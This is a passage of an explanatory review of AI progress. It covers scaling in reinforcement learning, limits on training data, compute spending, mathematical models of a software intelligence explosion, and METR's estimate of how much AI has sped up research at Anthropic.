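R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling (this A is not the coefficient of the loss curve). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how quickly it approaches the ceiling. With B = 1, for example, the model makes 90% of its possible gain at nine times C_mid. Reaching 99% takes 99 times C_mid, or eleven times as much compute as reaching 90%.

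Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a different training objective also raised it. Other common techniques, such as choosing the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked best with little compute did worse with more, but developers can often spot this early. For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the result at 100,000.

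The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, so a larger pretrained model can raise it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that larger ones learned more efficiently, but the benefit diminished as size increased. At equal compute, a 32-billion-parameter model initially beat the 72-billion one because the smaller model could take more training steps.

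Reinforcement learning also looks more or less predictable depending on how success is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average reward was hard to extrapolate, so they compared agents on the same game levels and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. These rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it on about four levels in five. The trend held up to 100 times the compute of the experiments used to forecast it. But the best model size in Craftax did not always increase with compute, and the researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

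Up to November 2026, Epoch AI's capabilities index shows no slowdown of the kind Ord's argument might suggest. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because other sources of progress could have made up for falling returns. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, and the company's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026.

Longer reasoning has a different drawback, because users pay for it every time they run the model. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the saving was about threefold. Smaller models that imitate larger ones may do better on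 benchmarks than in practice, so the true decline could be slower. Chips are also getting better at this work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

### The shortage of human text

Under the Chinchilla rule, developers increase model size and data in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. New methods could help developers get more from that text or replace some of it with data that people did not write.

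Liu and Gore think developers can reuse text more than they do now. In their theory, the number of useful training steps limits pretraining more than the amount of unique text does. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, another pass through it could lower the loss further. This is a prediction from theory, since large-scale pretraining has so far used most text about once.

Reinforcement learning creates new data as the model works. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games. The rules determined who had won, so it could learn from a game even when both sides had played badly. A program can similarly check a mathematical answer or test a piece of code.

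Synthetic text often has no such check. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output can learn its own mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues warn that quality may decline over successive rounds. They think more capable models might avoid this with accurate simulations, interactive environments and search. For example, a model could use a lot of compute to search for good solutions, and developers could train the next model to produce those solutions directly, but only if they can tell which solutions are good.

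The supply of problems is limited too. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on mathematics problems drawn from a set of about 53,000. Reinforcement learning also provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as predicting text, according to Ord. It can ease a shortage of text, but it requires much more compute.

### Why large chip stocks could cause a jump

A developer who wants ten times as much effective compute usually has to wait for new chips. A new method that runs on existing chips and needs only a tenth as much compute to reach the same performance could provide that increase almost at once. The more chips the developer has when the method is discovered, the more capable the resulting model could be. If performance also improves faster with added compute under the new method, its advantage over the old one would grow with the number of chips.

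The date of a discovery therefore matters. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, about 16 times as much compute would be available for a breakthrough that came three years later. With the exponents of 0.05 and 0.06 from the earlier example, the new method's advantage would then be 1.7 times as large.

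A developer might also rent or buy chips that others own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found in 2026 that much of the world's AI compute was outside the leading companies. These companies may control a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more on the production of new chips.

One objection is that developers must first tune a new method at scale, and the University of Chicago review on Epoch AI's site supports this. A commenter on the Epoch AI article replies that careful researchers could, in principle, use small tests to predict large gains, even when the tests themselves show none.

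Khatri and colleagues' work suggests that compute for tuning need not be a serious obstacle. Their 400,000 GPU-hours equal two hours on 200,000 GPUs, the number xAI used for Grok 4 (though the chips differ). Tuning for a much larger model could take far more compute, however. The time tuning takes is harder to reduce, because researchers must see the results of one experiment before they design the next.

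The spread of reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a rough idea of the delay. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and xAI published the chart for Grok 4 ten months later. The gains came quickly, but over several model releases rather than in a single jump. Developers could add this method to models they had already pretrained, whereas a replacement for pretraining would require more rebuilding. If the replacement needed brain-like chips, which Genewein and colleagues mention as one possibility, it might not run efficiently on existing chips.

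### Whether efficiency reduces spending on compute

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that such efficiency gains are likely to increase demand for chips, although many commentators in early 2025 expected them to reduce it.

Lower costs can raise or lower total spending. If the cost of a task halves and customers buy three times as much, total spending rises by 50%, but if they buy only 1.5 times as much, it falls by 25%. Economists call a rise in total use after an efficiency gain the Jevons paradox, but it doesn't always happen. Epoch AI notes that efficiency has often increased water use, while better fuel economy in cars mostly saves money. For AI, the outcome depends on whether it can substitute for other things people buy, especially human labour.

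Efficiency gains can also change the benefit of training a larger model. A constant-factor gain doesn't change the scaling exponent, so doubling compute still removes the same share of the reducible loss. A steeper scaling curve means each doubling removes a larger share. A new way to spend compute can be even more attractive, because the first large proportional increases take little compute.

Spending has kept rising as efficiency has improved. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Customers are paying for much of this growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion.

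These figures show that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending. We can't tell from them how much of the increase in spending was due to efficiency gains, because funding and competition also grew, and nobody can observe what companies would have spent with worse algorithms.

A company can use less compute to train a new model than it used for the previous one, even as its total spending on compute rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's. It also projected that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

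The history of computers suggests this could eventually change. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of US GDP by 2000, then fell as a share of GDP as markets became saturated. If AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot, more efficient algorithms might likewise reduce spending on compute. Epoch AI thinks spending on AI that could replace most workers would have far more room to grow, because wages and other pay are about 60% of US GDP, while all computing hardware is about 0.6%.

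### What a paradigm shift would look like in trend data

If a new learning method gave a single constant gain, AI capability would jump once and then grow at its old rate. If it made the scaling curve steeper, capability would grow faster for as long as compute kept growing. If it created a new use for compute, progress would be fast while the amount of compute used there caught up, and would then return to the old rate from a higher level.

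*METR Time Horizons* interprets the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 as this kind of catch-up, driven by reinforcement learning. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven, they would end up about ten times longer than the old trend predicted. It forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. One reader pointed out that the 80% horizons already seemed to follow that pattern, growing rapidly up to o3 and then at roughly the earlier rate. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown. Reinforcement learning also added to the existing paradigm, so it is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a new method replaced that paradigm.

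A steeper curve would be hard to recognise in a chart of progress over time. If the old method had an exponent of 0.05 and the new one 0.06, and compute grew fourfold a year, the new method's advantage would grow by a factor of only 1.32 a year. That is small compared with the spread in estimates of yearly algorithmic progress, which range from a factor of about 2.5 to 6. Researchers could detect the change more reliably by training both methods at several compute budgets and checking whether the gap widened.

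*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how this uncertainty affects forecasts. It models capability as a straight line:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The paper's main estimate assumes that better algorithms raise b, which adds the same capability at every compute budget. If they raise k instead, they add more capability at larger budgets. Both assumptions can fit much of the same history, but they lead to different estimates of what better software could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

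A new learning method might at first do worse than the old one at equal compute, because researchers would not yet know how to tune it. Companies would keep using the old method for their best models, so the new one would not affect charts of the best available AI until it overtook the old one.

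## How automated research speeds up its own progress

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better algorithms and new learning methods. When they make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more of these systems, which can then improve the software again. This software loop needs no new chips, so it could run faster than any loop that depends on building factories and data centres. It speeds up if the research workforce grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and slows down if not.

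Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both outcomes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, while the number of researchers doubles.

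### Jones's equation

The usual mathematical version of this argument starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress across an economy:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ measures how much more a larger team achieves. It is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes efficiency rise about 1.5 times as fast. β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the team's percentage gain falls by about 24%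 every time efficiency doubles.

A company with only human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to maintain a steady growth rate. With AI researchers, efficiency gains enlarge the team. If C is the compute that runs them, the amount of research labour is

L = C × A

because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

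dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, C is constant and the growth rate of efficiency depends only on A. The growth rate rises as efficiency improves if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, its growth slows.

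Each doubling of efficiency divides a team's growth rate by 2^β, and each doubling of labour multiplies it by 2^λ, so one doubling of labour can make up for λ/β doublings of efficiency. Researchers can therefore estimate r before anyone has fully automated research, by comparing how fast efficiency and human effort have grown.

Here are two cases with λ = 0.6, in which the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

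| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Exponent λ−β | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Growth rate after efficiency rises 32-fold | Twice the original | Half the original |
| Time for efficiency to rise 32-fold | 23 months | 40 months |

The two cases look similar early on. After one doubling, the growth rate is 15% higher in the first and 13% lower in the second, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data.

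Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β rather than for λ/β. His r and λ/β are always on the same side of 1, but they are equal only if β is 1 or if λ and β are the same. In the first case above, his r would be 1.2 instead of 1.5. All the estimates of r below are estimates of λ/β.

This ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, r is again 1.5, but the growth rate doubles after an eightfold rise in efficiency instead of a 32-fold one.

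The step L = C × A is exact only for run-time efficiency, where halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher doubles the number a company can run. Training efficiency lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, but doesn't let it run more copies. Chan and colleagues show that the result is the same if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but they call that assumption questionable. Doubling researchers' intelligence may be worth much more than doubling their number, or it may be worth less. Ord says the equation describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence. He thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

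### How fast the loop would start

Full automation would speed up research at once, whatever the value of r, because a leading company could run far more AI researchers than the thousands of people it employs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough run-time compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be off by about a factor of ten either way.

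That calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models. Forethought points out that the first systems to match human experts might need to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. But efficiency gains would soon lower the cost. Forethought roughly guesses that software efficiency, which it thinks now doubles about every six months, would then double every month or two.

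From there, r matters. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, Forethought calculates that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year, so even a loop that is fading could bring a year of very fast progress. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. (Both sequences use λ = 1.)

### Estimates of r

Forethought relied mainly on studies by Epoch AI that measure research effort by the number of researchers in a field. For the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, the central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software varied widely:

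| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures for AI research as a whole. They thought that counting improvements after pretraining and models running faster might up to double r, and that counting new capabilities might double it again. That gave a range of about 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress happened while compute was growing, and the software loop has to work without that growth. Their adjustments are informed guesses, and they change the estimate about as much as the differences between fields do.

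In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Language models are also the only field with a 90% range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

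The number of papers is a poor measure of the research effort behind language models, partly because ideas move between fields. The Transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision research. Counting only language papers leaves out such work, but adding every vision paper would include much that never helped language models. The data on efficiency are just as poor, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field and so had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace.

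They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's own inputs. If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines compute and staff:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

These logarithmic growth rates correspond to yearly increases of 3-fold in efficiency, 3.7-fold in compute spending and 2.3-fold in staff. The weight on compute is 0.67. This measure of research effort leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise r.

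Holding compute fixed requires a larger correction. If labour and experimental compute combine as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, with a weight of about two-thirds on compute, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. The correction is this large only if experiments keep needing as much compute as before. If every efficiency gain reduced the compute needed per experiment in the same proportion, as Davidson's argument about smaller experiments suggests, the number of experiments that could be run on the same compute would grow along with the workforce, and r would need no correction.

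Chan and colleagues add that past estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from scale. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out later stages of training and tools. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, though many mediocre researchers may never replace a brilliant one.

### How large the acceleration could be

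Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if r stayed at the levels that Ho and Whitfill found from papers. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate rises with A^0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, and the software would by then be more than 350 times as efficient.

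A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They say their data can't separate λ from β well, and they hope the ratio of the two is more reliable. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

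It also requires software to have enough room for improvement, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the best that a given stock of chips can support. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should be only slightly above human level. Training the first systems that can automate AI research will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that software can still become much more efficient.

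Davidson and Tom Houlden combined these uncertainties in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model takes ranges for the initial speed-up, r and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period. Much of the input is judgment, so these figures are best read as a summary of what two well-informed people believe.

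A more general problem with all these calculations is that economists have tested Jones's equation on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while the software loop might multiply the number of researchers by a thousand or more. The equation puts no limit on how much of the work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough of them it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much additional research can achieve at one time. Trammell's model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

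### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

These estimates of r concern full automation. While people still do part of the work, doubling the efficiency of AI software does less than double research effort, so r above 1 is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this earlier stage. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, chips and every other outside input stopped growing. It would if

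r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They set r to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. To meet the condition, one more point of capability must then raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to it made the company's research 15% more productive.

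The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

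Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and the threshold is sensitive to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If research effort triples each year, but efficiency grows faster than threefold, r rises and the threshold falls:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All three yearly gains are published estimates. The highest, from Anson Ho, covers every stage of training. The 9% would be just about enough with the middle figure and more than enough with the highest. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grew sixfold a year while efficiency still tripled, r would fall to about 0.6 and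 the threshold would rise to 25%.

The 9% is just as uncertain. It is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them and because speeding up an engineer's tasks raises total research effort by less. It could still be too low for the newest models. If productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the recent figure would be above 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and Chan and colleagues read the result as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

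The assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does may also be wrong, because some algorithms are useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once algorithmic efficiency exceeds training compute, improving the algorithms further doesn't raise capability. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for different ones.

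Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI could be much better at improving some parts of the training process, such as code whose speed a program can measure, than others. Suppose that training needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI has improved less slow it down.

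A lasting acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires only the skills needed to find better algorithms, and AI might become superhuman at those while its other abilities improve slowly for lack of data. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster and faster without much effect on the rest of the economy.

AI companies could settle much of this with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To measure the effect of an extra point directly, a company could also randomly give some teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much research they produce.

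### From continuous growth to generations

If r is above 1 and stays there, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the case with β = 0.4, efficiency would become infinite after about 46 months, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation would stop fitting before then, just as an exponential curve stops fitting a growing population when the population runs short of food or space.

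However, whether efficiency heads towards a singularity depends on the form of the equation as well as on r. In Jones's equation, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this isn't true of every equation. If dA/dt = A × log A, the growth rate rises forever, but A stays finite at every date. Something like this could happen if each AI researcher's output rose slowly with the size of the workforce, because researchers learned a little from one another.

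Only a narrow range of continuous equations behaves this way. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time that each turn of the loop takes. Jones's equation feeds every tiny gain straight back into research, but developers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one full turn the generation time, by analogy with epidemics, where it is the time from one infection to the next. If A_n is the level of AI after n generations, then

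A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f is the improvement that one generation makes. With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 2, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. That is extremely fast, but every value is finite. If generations have a fixed length, only a finite number of them fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so no choice of f can produce a singularity.

The difference can be very large. The table below compares the continuous equation with a version with three-month generations, both for β = 0.4. In the second version, the level of AI at the start of each generation determines how fast research goes until the next one.

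| Months | Efficiency, continuous | Efficiency, three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 38 | 15 |
| 36 | 1,800 | 110 |
| 45 | 48 million | 820 |
| 48 | No finite value | 1,800 |

Growth accelerates in both columns, but in the continuous equation most of it comes in the last few months before the singularity, when improvements would have to feed back into research within days and then within minutes.

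### When growth can become infinite

If generations get shorter, a singularity becomes possible again. Ord proves a theorem that gives the exact conditions. Let T_n be the length of the nth generation. The level of AI reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, two things are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
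- A_n eventually passes every finite level as the generations go on.

The proof takes three steps. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so their combined improvement is finite. If A_n never passes some level, more generations won't take it past that level. If the total time is finite and A_n eventually passes every level, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

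Suppose the generations last half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Together they take one year, so even if each generation added only the same fixed amount to A, A would be infinite by the end of that year. If they instead last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their lengths also shrink towards zero, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the improvements are. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends far more on the length of the generations than on the size of each improvement, which only has to avoid shrinking too quickly.

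The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the first type in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the researchers to do every step faster, including building the new machines.

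Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI take anywhere from decades (replacing today's method of printing chips) to months (improving pretraining) to seconds (changing the program that gives a model tools and instructions). AI could greatly shorten many of these loops, but each probably has some minimum length. Very fast growth without a singularity is then the default. Such growth requires only that improvements grow more than in proportion to A, not that generation times shrink to zero.

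He sketches how an intelligence explosion might go if each generation improved AI by about the same proportion. At first, progress is exponential, at a pace set by human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once generations reach their minimum length, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

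This makes it hard to recognise an explosion from early data. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a forecaster using Jones's equation might conclude that a singularity was coming, but if the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching one. Values of r measured over a few years are evidence about what comes next, but they can't settle it, because r and the generation time can both change later. A shrinking doubling time doesn't settle it either, because it can result from larger improvements in each generation while generations stay the same length.

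The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon could go to infinity once a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task it tests, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. An explosion also doesn't need infinite growth to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

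### The retraining delay

Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every generation needs a new run of that length, a company can complete at most four generations a year. If each generation is twice as efficient as the last, software would improve 16-fold a year. That is much faster than the usual estimate of threefold, but the growth would still be exponential at a constant rate. To accelerate, the company would have to make larger improvements in each generation or complete generations faster.

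Better algorithms can shorten training, but efficiency used to save time can't also make the model more capable. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. A company could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. A fast-moving company would have a strong reason to shorten training, because a model that took months to train would be out of date when it was finished.

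Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, since training runs could keep getting shorter until they took almost no time. Ord expects their length to reach a minimum. This disagreement matters less if the minimum is short. Suppose a company's first run takes 13 weeks and each run is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum, infinitely many runs would fit into 130 weeks. With a minimum of one week, the company reaches that limit after about 25 generations and 120 weeks. It can't reach a singularity, but it can now complete 52 generations a year instead of four. A two-month minimum would change the outcome far more than a one-week minimum would.

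Companies can also improve AI without training a new model from scratch, by fine-tuning an existing one, writing better prompts, giving it better tools or connecting several copies so that they check one another's work. One analysis that Forethought cites found that a single such technique often helped as much in a particular domain as five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as 100 times. More efficient code for running a model helps even sooner, because the company can run more copies of it as soon as the code is installed.

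Ord doubts that these quick loops can produce much progress on their own. An agent that repeatedly redesigns the tools around itself will probably make some progress and then run out of useful changes, because its underlying model stays the same. The low ceilings that Cunningham and colleagues describe support this view.

The record of reinforcement learning suggests that the limit may be some distance off. OpenAI reportedly made large gains from o1 through to the GPT-5 series without replacing the underlying pretrained model. The new training stages it used needed a great deal of compute and time, so each generation was shorter than a full retraining but still lasted months. A software loop would probably combine changes to tools and code every few days, further training every few weeks or months, and a new pretrained model when the other improvements began to run out. Its overall speed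 would depend on how much each kind of improvement could add before a slower one was needed. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

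## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies publish many figures on how much of their work AI does, but hardly any on how much AI speeds up their research. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside in 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with most of the increase. The estimate of the pace has a wide range, and AI's share of the increase is even less certain, because more compute and new training methods could have caused the same increase.

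### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Together they put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of the information, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of the speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

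METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public, though METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but not most of the evidence about what caused it.

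METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The published calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on which models and methods go into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
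|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An earlier Anthropic system card put the acceleration at about 1.7, and Mowshowitz says the figure rose to 1.9 because recent internal models were added.

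This index rises by roughly the same number of points each time effective compute doubles. For the index to rise twice as fast, the factor by which effective compute grows each year must therefore be squared. If effective compute had been growing 11.25-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would now have to grow about 127-fold a year.

### Training compute and the 80% estimate

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in that compute does not explain the acceleration. The same example makes this plausible. In it, physical compute grew 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If algorithmic efficiency had kept growing threefold a year, physical compute would have had to grow about 42-fold a year to double the overall rate of progress.

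METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice. METR calls the judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the early acceleration in late 2025. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current increase were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

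Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to produce such a result. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Let *c* be the share of earlier progress that came from training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the overall pace then requires software to improve faster by a factor of

(2 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This is 2.5 if compute supplied a third of earlier progress and 3 if it supplied half, which matches Cotra's range.

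Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so their labour has to speed up by more than software does. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula, and experimental compute stays on its old trend, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress. The answer changes a lot with the weight:

| Weight on labour | Labour gain needed for 2.5 times the software progress | For 3 times |
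|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 6-fold | 9-fold |
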